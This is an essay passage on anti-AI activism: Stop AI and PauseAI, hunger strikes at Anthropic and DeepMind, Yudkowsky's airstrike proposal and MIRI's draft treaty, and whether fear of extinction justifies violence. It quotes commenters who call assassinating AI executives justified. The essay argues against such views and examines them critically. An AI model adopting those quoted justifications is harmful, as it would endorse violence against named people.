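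Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, gives a different reason for disruption. After the attack on Altman's home, she told Goldman that nonviolent organizing was all the more important, "to give people something other than violence to do." On this view, frightened people who are told only that everyone may die soon and that they should write to Congress might conclude that nobody is serious. Joining a blockade lets them take risks and make sacrifices alongside comrades who will notice if they start to talk about weapons. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, made a related point about the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. He said they turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

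This is probably the best argument for Stop AI's existence, but it is very hard to test because nobody can count the people who would have become violent without a sit-in to join. The two known cases give it little support. Kirchner helped invent the movement's disruptive nonviolence and was about as involved in it as anyone, yet he reportedly gave up on nonviolence. The man accused of the April attack had found Stop AI's online forum several months earlier. He asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he went silent when the answer was yes. Still, Stop AI's members noticed the change in Kirchner and called the police, which they might not have been able to do if he had been alone.

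### Hunger strikes

A strict rule against lawbreaking doesn't prevent hunger strikes, which are usually legal, at least on a public sidewalk. A hunger strike can kill the person doing it, unlike chaining the door of an empty office, which the rule would forbid.

Reichstadter began his hunger strike on September 1, 2025, with a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic. In 2022, he had gone two weeks without food outside a Florida mayor's office over climate change. This time he called on Anthropic's managers and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately, and he wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet had begun their strikes at Google DeepMind by mid-September, when The San Francisco Standard interviewed two of the three men by video (*Hunger strikers in SF and London*, 2025).

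The London demand was much easier to meet than Reichstadter's. According to a statement from that strike, it was for DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis could have said this without halting any work. Neither company responded, according to Morgan, but several technology and business publications covered the strikes. Reichstadter later said he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down."

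Many people who share the strikers' fears thought the strikes were a mistake. In the discussion under the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, one commenter predicted that the strikes would mostly impress people who already agreed, and suspected that their real purpose was to show loyalty to other radicals. The commenter also thought that the strikers were harming themselves and that attention from their own circle would encourage others to copy them, and was worried enough to report the post to the moderators. Someone else replied that members of the effective altruism movement are far too quick to dismiss hunger strikes, given how little good evidence there is about them.

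Elsewhere, one critic argued for a strong presumption that people who decide to risk their lives for the cause have miscalculated, especially when others with the same values think the sacrifice won't work. Another complained that a hunger strike makes whoever refuses the demand look like a villain. A defender of the strikes asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing something wrong. That is a fair reply, but a hunger strike implies more than a picket does, because if the striker dies, the public may hold the company responsible for a death it didn't cause.

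The worry about imitation has proved reasonable. Reichstadter inspired Trazzi, and Elliot Callender chose the same company as Reichstadter for his own strike in November 2026. One sign there reads "Stop doing Really Stupid Idea," a mocking play on RSI, short for recursive self-improvement. Davis reported that several other people joined Callender in skipping Thanksgiving dinner. TechSpot points out that Anthropic could meet one of Callender's conditions on its own, and that doing so would end the strike.

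He has also talked about continuing for a dangerously long time. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying it "would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days" and adds that he may target OpenAI next. Counting from November 23, the fortieth day would be New Year's Day. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 survived between 46 and 73 days, so a strike of 40 days or more would bring him close to the range in which people die. It would also put pressure on Anthropic in a way the forum critics disliked, since he presents the company's embarrassment as the point.

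### Human barricades

In early December 2026, Pho asked whether the movement was ready for human barricades, in which people block an entrance with their bodies. Among the activists who have spoken publicly, those who have already tried it are the most in favor. Shortly before his arrest in December 2025, Reichstadter said that everyone who understands the threat has a responsibility "to take direct nonviolent action immediately." He was blocking a doorway again in November 2026. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she wanted people from every walk of life to stand up to the billionaires behind AI, "through civil disobedience, a hunger strike, however."

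Stop AI has become more cautious in practice, and its approach is now close to what PauseAI has done all along. Even before the court ordered Kaufmyn to keep away from OpenAI, she and her fellow organizers had started to shift their attention from company offices to City Hall because, she told Gazetteer SF, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies." She hoped to begin with the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, an old acquaintance.

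## State enforcement and private violence

Kaufmyn wants legislators to stop the AI companies, which means she ultimately wants somebody to use force. If a country banned superintelligence and a company kept building it, armed police would have to go in and switch off the machines. Hardly anyone would call Kaufmyn violent for wanting that. The same reasoning is less comfortable when the ban is global and the datacenter belongs to a country with its own army. Yudkowsky extended it to airstrikes in 2023, and people still argue about whether he was calling for violence.

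### The TIME article

Yudkowsky had declined to sign FLI's open letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. So he proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce the strongest models, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient.

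The article became notorious for a sentence about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a computing cluster, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs.

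A reporter asked about the article at a White House briefing, and many people online took it as a call for violence. Yudkowsky published clarifications on March 30 and 31. He wrote that all law rests on force and that honest writers should admit it, since an effective treaty may mean "sanctions that will starve families" or even a war. But he thought it a misuse of language to call this advocating violence, because people who say they don't endorse violence aren't usually proposing to abolish the police. He also denied having suggested nuclear strikes. He was willing to risk the *other* country using nuclear weapons after a conventional strike destroyed its datacenter.

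Most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he conceded to his critics that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten to strike a country that never signed. The nearest precedent he could offer was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that strike as a violation of the UN Charter.

### The misquotations

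Three years later, Yudkowsky was still complaining in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that opponents made up quotations, specifically "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters." He wrote neither phrase in TIME, and he thought he had worded the sentence quite carefully, though the magazine gave him only one day. When people tell him that their version means the same thing, he answers that if the difference is worth lying about, it must be important.

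Loose paraphrases of Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal are easy to find. Haldar wrote in *AI doomers will doom us* that Yudkowsky "blithely advocates airstriking datacenters," with no mention of a treaty. Wil Perkins, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused him of "calling for literal nuclear strikes and great power war." Futurism accurately quoted the airstrike sentence and included the condition about countries outside the agreement, but added that he wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary," which he hadn't written. The story's web address includes the words "bomb datacenters."

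The word "bombing" isn't much of a distortion by itself, since airstrikes usually involve bombs. But the short version omits the rest of the sentence, so someone who knows only that version wouldn't learn that Yudkowsky meant air forces acting to protect an international ban, and might think a truck bombing by a private individual would also fit his proposal.

Critics are wrong to attribute nuclear strikes to Yudkowsky's TIME article, but they have a better excuse than he allows. On the Bankless podcast, earlier in 2023, he wondered aloud how the world might reach a treaty under which the United States and China "would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a cluster. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* doesn't mention the podcast, but a commenter under it found the transcript, and then noted that Yudkowsky had specifically withdrawn the remark. He now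 thinks a conventional missile would be enough, and he counts the taboo against using nuclear weapons first among the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War.

The dispute resumed after the April 2026 attack on Altman's property. John Alioto, an AI engineer, argued on Liron Shapira's show that the TIME sentence was violent rhetoric that had helped create the situation. Shapira thinks the sentence only describes how any strictly enforced global treaty has to work, and he seems right about its meaning. Alioto's separate claim about its effects would need evidence that the attacker had read the sentence and taken it as encouragement.

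### Force that people can see coming

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with a line from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, who said that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. If you don't pay, you get a fine. If you don't pay the fine, you go to jail, and if you try to escape, someone will shoot you. Yudkowsky, an old-school libertarian, took this to heart as a child. He still thinks it is true but has come to think it leaves something out.

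In a well-run country, people know that they can pay their taxes and not get shot. Force comes from only a few sources, which for an American are the country, state, county and city, and even "a relatively dumb person" can learn their rules. He calls force lawful when people can predict and avoid it, and are meant to. Private violence can come from anybody, for reasons the victim may never have heard of, so nobody can learn enough rules to be safe from it. He thinks this difference matters even when the law is bad. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest suffers an injustice, but knows how to avoid something worse.

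He doesn't claim that lawful force is always right or that unlawful force is always wrong. In his 2023 clarifications, he allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid on a federal arsenal in 1859.

Yudkowsky thinks who regulates a product should depend on whom it can harm. If it endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can decide. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks it needs a treaty. Even if datacenters were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the AI that kills everyone. He would have governments gather the expensive chips into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision, and he says it would be beneath him to "pretend that this is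 not an invocation of force." Anyone, including Altman, could avoid that force by not building superintelligence.

### A secret datacenter

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, has drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version led by the United States and China. An annotated version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Member countries would have to place under monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025. Member countries would also have to ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training GPT-4, which was released in 2023, took more than ten times that many.

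Suppose that North Korea, Yudkowsky's own example, stays out of the agreement, steals some chips and builds a hidden datacenter. The members learn of it from a satellite or a defector and demand that North Korea shut it down. When it refuses, they cut off trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. Then they give a last warning, which Yudkowsky has suggested could read "Shut down your datacenter or it will be destroyed by conventional weapons." If North Korea keeps the datacenter running, the members destroy it with a missile.

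Under Article XII of the draft, the attackers must publicly explain what they hit, why, and what would make them stop. They may not annex territory or use the strike to bring down the government. A council of member states then reviews whether the strike was necessary and proportionate. North Korea is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky doubts that it would use them to retaliate against a strike, but he would go ahead with the strike anyway.

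Suppose a man in San Francisco decides that an AI company is going to kill everyone, and sets fire to its office. The company has broken no published rule, and nobody has told its staff what they must do to avoid being attacked. Even if they closed the lab, they couldn't be sure that he would stop, or that someone with a different theory about which labs are dangerous wouldn't attack them too. Nobody has to justify the attack to a council afterwards. Other companies would also continue the research, which is Yudkowsky's main practical reason for calling such attacks useless.

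The contrast is real, but MIRI's drafts make it less sharp than Yudkowsky does. Sanctions come first only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations," so an urgent strike might come without warning. The public explanation can wait until "security permits." The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the limits on training immediately, for up to thirty days, so a permitted computation could become forbidden overnight. One precedent in the annotated draft is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet was secret, which makes it nearly the opposite of predictable force.

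The review might not be very useful either. In the version MIRI summarizes, the council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide unanimously, so each could presumably block a finding against itself. The annotated draft is better on this point because the council would have fifteen members and decide by majority vote.

The strike's legality is also doubtful. The drafters rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." A datacenter isn't an armed attack, but they argue that superintelligence might arise so fast that states would have to act first. Members also promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but North Korea, as a non-signatory, would have made no such promise. The drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law." The strike could therefore be "lawful" in Yudkowsky's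 sense, because it would come from a known source under published rules, even if many lawyers called it a crime.

Better drafting could fix some of this, but it could do little for a technician on the night shift in the North Korean datacenter, who had no say in the government's answer to the ultimatum and may never have heard of it. The missile would be about as predictable to that technician as a firebomb. Under the draft, states are to minimize such harm "wherever practical."

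MIRI and Yudkowsky put the threat in writing because they hope nobody will ever have to carry it out. A country that knows exactly what will provoke an attack can avoid provoking it. Yudkowsky cites Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939, which on one view happened partly because Hitler read Britain's politely worded warnings as conciliatory. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed this and blamed Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, for persuading him that the British were bluffing. If so, Hitler might not have believed a blunter warning either.

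### Four objections

Anyone who agrees with O'Rourke could reply that Yudkowsky has only given state violence a nicer name. Yudkowsky concedes that a bullet does the same damage whoever fires it, but answers that people who live under law care a great deal whether they can avoid the bullet, and that this is what they usually mean when they distinguish law from violence. That is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. PauseAI can forbid its members to hit anyone and still ask for a ban that police would enforce, just as a shopkeeper who would never hit anyone can call the police about a robbery. A strict pacifist could still object, but would have to object to the shopkeeper as well. To show that the ban itself would be just, Yudkowsky would still need his whole argument about extinction.

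Another commenter thought that the real choice was between coercion and persuasion, and doubted that coercion could hold back something so profitable. Yudkowsky's essay offers a partial answer from the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them, but an inspection regime greatly slowed their spread for decades without one. The comparison looks too hopeful because AI chips have many more peaceful uses than enriched uranium. But MIRI points out that most of the chips pass through a few companies, so governments could control them there.

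States also act arbitrarily. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* followed the argument but found the idea of lawful force unintuitive, and later realized that this came from living in Russia. There, the reader said, the authorities write laws so that everybody breaks them. The fraud law can cover almost any business, and calling the war in Ukraine a war is a felony, so officials can punish whomever they like and still claim to follow the law. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by limiting his claim to "a high-functioning ideal state."

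That limit saves the distinction, but it also means that a government can fail to meet the standard for lawful force. A police raid under a law that nobody could obey is then closer to banditry than to taxation. Another commenter noticed a further gap. If what matters is that people can predict and avoid the force, it is unclear why it has to come from a state. A secret society could publish its rules, warn every lab with more than a certain number of chips, and burn down only the labs that ignored the warning. It might well be more predictable than the Russian police. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a second society could then publish different rules, and a third, until nobody could keep track of them all. That is a decent reason to want few sources of force, but it doesn't prevent a bad government from being one of them.

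A treaty might still work in such a country. The Russian reader pointed out that the government had recently ordered technology companies to block customers who use VPNs, software that hides what people do online, and the companies had complied. It could probably close a datacenter the same way. But its citizens would have little protection against officials who used the treaty as an excuse to raid someone else.

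History also complicates the distinction between state enforcement and private violence. The English Parliament went to war with Charles I in 1642, and the American colonists with George III in 1775, without the authority of the governments they were fighting, and many people think they were right. One commenter argued that Parliament's force was legitimate because of its "fidelity to norms the Crown was violating," not because of its place within the state. Another defended the colonists on the grounds that they had declared a new government first and then defended it. Someone replied that the colonists fought at Lexington and Concord in April 1775 and invaded Quebec that year, but didn't declare independence until July 1776.

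This objection works against anyone who thinks only an existing government may ever use force. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to think so, given what he wrote about John Brown. The objection gives much less support to someone who wants to attack an AI company. Parliament and the Continental Congress did several things that one person with a bottle of gasoline does not. As assemblies, they claimed to speak for a people, argued in public from existing law, and raised armies whose commanders could negotiate or surrender, so their enemies knew whom they were fighting and what might end the war.

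It is harder to say what people should do if governments never act. "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" asked one commenter. The commenter who had brought up Parliament wrote that we shouldn't even hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone." Someone replied to the first commenter that defeating the American and Chinese militaries would be harder than getting legislation passed. This is true, but it doesn't tell us whether fighting would be wrong. A better reply is that governments haven't yet refused to act. Activists can still vote, lobby, sue and march, and some lawmakers are listening, including those in Britain who signed ControlAI's statement. That reply will get weaker if years pass without action, and it was always weak in countries without free elections.

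Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war. The remaining objection is that if he can accept a risk of millions of deaths, he has no clear principle for objecting to the burning of one office. *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026), a blog post that blames the AI industry for exaggerating its own product, argues that if you take the executives' talk of extinction at face value, "acting with force to stop it would be a rational action." Perkins predicted that such messaging would lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI.

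Yudkowsky distinguishes state enforcement from private violence by who uses force and under what rules, not by the amount of harm. Many people support nuclear deterrence, which carries some risk of killing hundreds of millions, but would be appalled if a neighbor shot a foreign diplomat. Similarly, someone who supports prisons can object to kidnapping. Yudkowsky's own example is that people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to spread and eventually be used built a coalition against proliferation instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of that effort despite their hostility.

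This reply works for people who want to keep force within known rules for its own sake. If they value the rules only as a way to survive, their refusal isn't principled and depends on whether private violence would help. Yudkowsky spends so much of the 2026 essay arguing that violence wouldn't help that some readers asked whether he would approve of terrorism that worked. He answered on social media that he had said no such thing, and linked to an old essay of his against letting ends justify means. So he has a principled objection, but someone who read only the 2026 essay could easily miss it.

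People can also find Yudkowsky's policy reckless without finding it inconsistent. Haldar complained that Yudkowsky was willing to doom humanity for real to prevent a doom that is still theoretical. Even if bombing a nuclear power's datacenter is lawful, whether it is worth the risk depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. It is a terrible idea if the chance is one in a thousand, but it might be worth the risk if extinction is close to certain, as Yudkowsky believes.

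### How other groups ask for a ban

Other groups that want governments to stop AI say much less about how to do it. The demands made by FLI, PauseAI and Stop AI, at least in their short forms, don't mention soldiers. In the TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot." Miotti had earlier helped draft a treaty that would cap the computing power available for training.

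Campaigners are probably reticent about this for tactical reasons, having seen the reaction to Yudkowsky's sentence. But they can support a treaty without supporting airstrikes, since most treaties rely only on sanctions or on the threat that other members will stop complying too. Yudkowsky would answer that a single holdout could kill everyone, so campaigners should at least say what to do about a country that ignores the sanctions.

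MIRI also discusses military enforcement, though in a much calmer tone than the TIME article. Scher and colleagues wrote of stopping dangerous research by "legal prohibitions and multifaceted verification." MIRI's 2026 summary lists sanctions and asset restrictions before "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations," and describes the treaty as a way to avoid war. MIRI argues that governments that understood the danger might attack each other's datacenters with or without a treaty, and that inspections would give them a reason not to. Members wouldn't have to enforce the ban against non-members themselves, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those who did.

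The idea of binding international rules has also reached people outside the movement. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent legal work on regulating AI across borders because of technology executives' warnings. An agreement as strict as MIRI's is still a long way off, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for it did not yet exist.

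## Moral and strategic reasons for refusing violence

Supporting a treaty that governments would enforce doesn't commit anyone to private attacks, but many critics think a sincere fear of extinction does. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected examples from the days after the April attack on Sam Altman's home. João Camargo wrote that if Altman and other AI leaders will probably cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified," and that it was incoherent to accept the premise but deny the conclusion. Another user, phrygian, argued that activists' only logical reason to avoid violence was that it works less well than other methods, and that their views therefore "justify violence of any kind."

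Written out step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. These people believe that AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Anyone who believes that should use any means that would prevent it.
3. Violence would help prevent it.
4. So they should favor violence. Since they say they refuse it, either the belief or the refusal is insincere.

The first step fits Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of extinction, better than it fits people who march mainly because they are worried about jobs. But this difference matters little, since even a one in ten chance of extinction would be terrifying.

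The last step would be weak even if everything before it were true. People often fail to do what their beliefs seem to require because they are afraid, unsure of themselves, or can't bear to hurt anyone. Many vegans believe that factory farms torture billions of animals, yet very few burn down farms, and hardly anybody concludes that the rest secretly approve of factory farming.

Mowshowitz describes the argument as a trap in which activists who accept the conclusion are treated as dangerous people who must be stopped, while those who reject it are treated as insincere about AI, so everyone can ignore them. Activists can escape by showing that just one of the steps is false. Yudkowsky denies that violence would help, and Mowshowitz denies that the danger would justify violence even if it helped.

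### Whether an attack would help

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that the AI industry can replace anything an attacker might destroy. If Demis Hassabis decided that AI was too dangerous and tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and hire someone else. If Google's founders shut down all their AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. Nvidia can sell every AI chip it makes, so if one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. No researcher holds a secret that the others couldn't discover, perhaps a few months later.

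Yudkowsky contrasts this with causes in which a small success still helps. If campaigners stop one coal plant, the world is slightly cooler. But he thinks shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die slightly later. In his view, only a ban that applied everywhere would save them, and firebombing can't bring one about.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a parent whose child has terminal cancer. He asks how certain of the diagnosis the parent must be before killing puppies, and answers that it doesn't matter, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer." A parent who was 99.9% certain and killed a hundred puppies still wouldn't help the child. The critics confuse how bad a danger is with whether a particular act would reduce it, and the example separates the two. Yudkowsky also uses it to mock the idea that an act must be powerful because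 it is terrible.

A commenter, Algon, agreed with the conclusion but thought the example missed how an attacker reasons. Nobody thinks puppies have anything to do with cancer, whereas whoever attacked Altman's home presumably thought Altman had a lot to do with AI. Algon guessed that the attacker saw Altman as part of what is driving the race and thought getting rid of him would gain time. A closer comparison would be a parent who kills cigarette smokers, or someone who bombs nuclear power plants, to end cancer. This criticism is fair, and the people who most need persuading are the most likely to notice the problem. But Algon's version still supports Yudkowsky, because even though smoking causes cancer, killing smokers wouldn't stop a daughter's tumor from coming back.

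Another commenter imagined an attacker trying to deter AI executives, who want money and prestige but don't want to die violently. A visible attack might make the job less attractive. Yudkowsky's point about replacements is a weaker answer here, because fear could deter the replacements too. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts the opposite effect, that leaders who feared for their lives would hurry to finish, hoping a technological lead would protect them. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. But the rewards are so big that some people would surely accept the risk, and an attack in San Francisco would hardly frighten researchers in Beijing.

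Yudkowsky's argument is weaker when he suggests that violence would achieve nothing. He concedes that losing some research would bring "slightly more time," which is what he wants a moratorium to provide. One commenter, who was defending lawful local campaigns and not violence, pointed out that if Google were ahead, closing its lab might gain months in which to pass laws or make progress on safety. Someone replied that political violence makes it harder to build the coalition that a worldwide ban would need. According to the forum post on rejecting violence, AI companies would also probably cite security to justify classifying their research and canceling outside audits, and payment processors and web hosts might drop AI safety groups.

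So the more defensible claim is that violence would hurt the chances of a ban more than it helped them, even if it delayed one company for a while. Another commenter urged Yudkowsky to say this instead, and worried that the stronger claim would make the essay seem less rational to the people it was meant to dissuade. The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it depends on weighing harms against benefits, and a desperate person could weigh them differently.

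### The research that activists cite

Yudkowsky also appeals to statistics. He writes that movements with nonviolent doctrines reach their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police, and that factions that abandon their morals lose public sympathy and then fail. He doesn't give a source, and several readers asked for one. The usual source is work by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which members of Stop AI liked to cite.

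*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had made a noticeable difference to the result. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

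Chenoweth and Stephan offered two main explanations. More people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign, which puts more pressure on the government. And when a government attacks unarmed protesters, its own officials and soldiers are more likely to turn against it than when the protesters are shooting back. Their data didn't show a significant effect of nonviolence on defections by soldiers, though they thought their measure might be too strict. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), a book with the same title as the article, presented the argument at length and won two major prizes.

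Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the comparison to 2019 and found almost the same averages among 565 finished campaigns: 51% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. But both methods had become much less successful. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns were still about four times as likely to succeed, but most failed. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports an even lower success rate for mass movements for democracy, which have lost about 90% of the time since 2010. However, Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) describes a study, led by Ilker Kalin, in which nonviolent movements also tended to succeed sooner, which would matter a lot to people who think they have only a few years.

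Other researchers doubt that the data can support such a strong conclusion. Historians record a civil war whoever wins, but a peaceful campaign that collapses after a few marches may leave little trace. If the data leave out many nonviolent failures, nonviolence will look more effective than it is. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this problem in 2008 and asked experts to help find missing cases, but a later critic listed 13 South American campaigns they had missed. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

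Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's main statistical models to see how much such gaps could matter. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough to overturn the main result. One more failure would barely change the raw success rates, but it could undo the attempt to show that nonviolence made the difference, and not something else about the countries or campaigns. Dworschak also found that in three of the book's eight models, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant by itself. The book marked it as significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant together. There is some justification for this, since Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolence works largely by attracting participants, but the table would mislead a casual reader.

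The dispute sharpened in 2026, when Crabtree and Holbein concluded in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that comparisons between countries provide "no clear basis" for thinking nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They also wrote that the book had misreported some results in a way that favored civil resistance. Chenoweth and Stephan posted a new erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables in April. In August they released a working paper, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects* as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong."

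Even if Chenoweth and Stephan are right about revolutions, their results may not apply to AI. PauseAI isn't trying to bring down a government, and its main opponents are companies, which don't depend on soldiers whose refusal to shoot can bring down a dictator. The 2008 study deliberately left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement, which would have been a closer comparison. The marches against AI have also drawn only hundreds of people, while according to Chenoweth the average nonviolent campaign since 2010 involved 1.3% of a country's population at its peak, which in the United States would be more than four million people.

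The violent campaigns in the comparison are an equally poor fit. Most come from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which have little in common with a lone attacker throwing a firebomb. Terrorism is a closer match. Stephan and Chenoweth didn't study it, but they cite the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that terrorists achieved their policy goals only 7% of the time.

A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed the research on protests, which are closer to what AI activists do. The commenter was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. The commenter found no decent evidence on what happens when a mostly peaceful movement has a violent fringe, which is the situation AI groups have to worry about. Another commenter was surprised that anyone could be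 even that confident, given how poor the data seemed.

Someone else complained that any such review suffers from publication bias, because "nobody wants to write the 'violent protests work' paper" and no reviewer wants to approve it. This commenter also argued that violent groups that win tend to hide or justify what they did, and can frighten people out of calling them violent. The commenter's example was that many former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, now have good university jobs. Another reader replied that their careers don't show that the bombings advanced the group's aims, which seems right.

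The complaint about journals is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation. In their article, Stephan and Chenoweth described the belief that violence works better as then the prevailing view in political science, and cited several scholars who thought terrorism could force concessions from democracies. Academics have also published criticism of the book. An activist who refused violence only because nonviolence wins twice as often would have had some reason to waver in the spring of 2026. But neither Dworschak nor Crabtree and Holbein found that violence works better, so their findings give nobody a reason to adopt it.

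### Whether high stakes justify any means

Mowshowitz also thinks that violence would fail, but adds that it "would be immoral even if it were effective." This is a reply to the claim that people who expect extinction should use any means that would prevent it. Yudkowsky's example of killing puppies doesn't test that claim, because killing them does no good. A better test is a case where a child needs a new heart and the parent could get one by killing a stranger. Most people would call that murder even though it would work, and they wouldn't conclude that a parent who refused didn't love the child.

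A critic could answer that the parent is trading one life for another, whereas an attacker might think that one death would save eight billion people. Some philosophers who take moral rules very seriously allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. The only exception Mowshowitz allows is the force a state needs to enforce its laws.

He probably doesn't need such an absolute rule. An exception looks most plausible when somebody knows that one killing would save everyone and that nothing else would. No attacker has been close to that position, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives. But for people who would accept that exception, the moral refusal also depends partly on what violence would achieve.

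### If violence seemed to work

Activists who reject violence only because they think it doesn't work could change their minds if it seemed effective, for example if a lab closed after a bombing and its rivals didn't take over the work. Critics suspect that activists who talk only about effectiveness have no other reason to reject violence.

Mowshowitz calls this perhaps the worst argument when people use it as an accusation. He says activists discuss effectiveness because that part isn't obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that attacking people is wrong. He compares the critics to someone who asks a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and is then angry at having had to ask. People normally talk this way. If a friend was thinking of robbing a bank, you might well say he would get caught, and nobody would infer that you approve of successful robberies.

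Yudkowsky's essay supports this explanation. He writes that he could have pointed out that people who fear extinction may also have morals, but that some readers would find this unconvincing. He instead chose an argument meant to work on everybody. According to one commenter, others in AI safety said that trying to murder Altman was evil for the usual reasons, but that this wouldn't persuade anyone already considering it.

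But Mowshowitz's answer relies on broad agreement that violence is wrong, and he gives reasons to doubt this agreement in the same post. He writes that a few years ago he could have said that most people firmly oppose political violence, but that polls no longer show this for large parts of the public. He was especially frightened by Instagram comments cheering on the attack. Well-known writers on AI risk probably do agree that violence is wrong. An organizer can't assume that every stranger who joins a chat server agrees, so it seems worth saying plainly, even if it feels unnecessary.

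A strategic refusal is also less fragile than critics suppose, because it usually rests on several reasons. Someone could stop believing that AI executives are replaceable and still think that an attack would turn the public against a treaty. But many of these reasons depend on hope. If no treaty is possible, an attack can't ruin the chances of getting one. A reader of the blog post *Terrorism is bad actually*, who was an early donor to MIRI, described someone who thinks that international cooperation is hopeless and that the danger is close. Violence might not change the outcome, the reader wrote, but "could it buy a month or two of normalcy for your loved ones?" The reader added that many people have seen dignity in going down fighting.

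Yudkowsky would still say that the attack wouldn't save anyone, and it is doubtful that it would gain even a month. But the strategic case against violence is much weaker for a person in that state of mind, and a moral objection would matter most. Killing a researcher to give your own family a few more ordinary weeks is wrong whether or not it works.

Stephan and Chenoweth write that the vast majority of people who take part in nonviolent campaigns have had no principled objection to violence. This doesn't establish that strategic reasons are enough to keep a movement peaceful. The study counted campaigns that used a significant amount of violence as violent ones, so it can't be used to work out how often a strategic commitment to nonviolence broke down.

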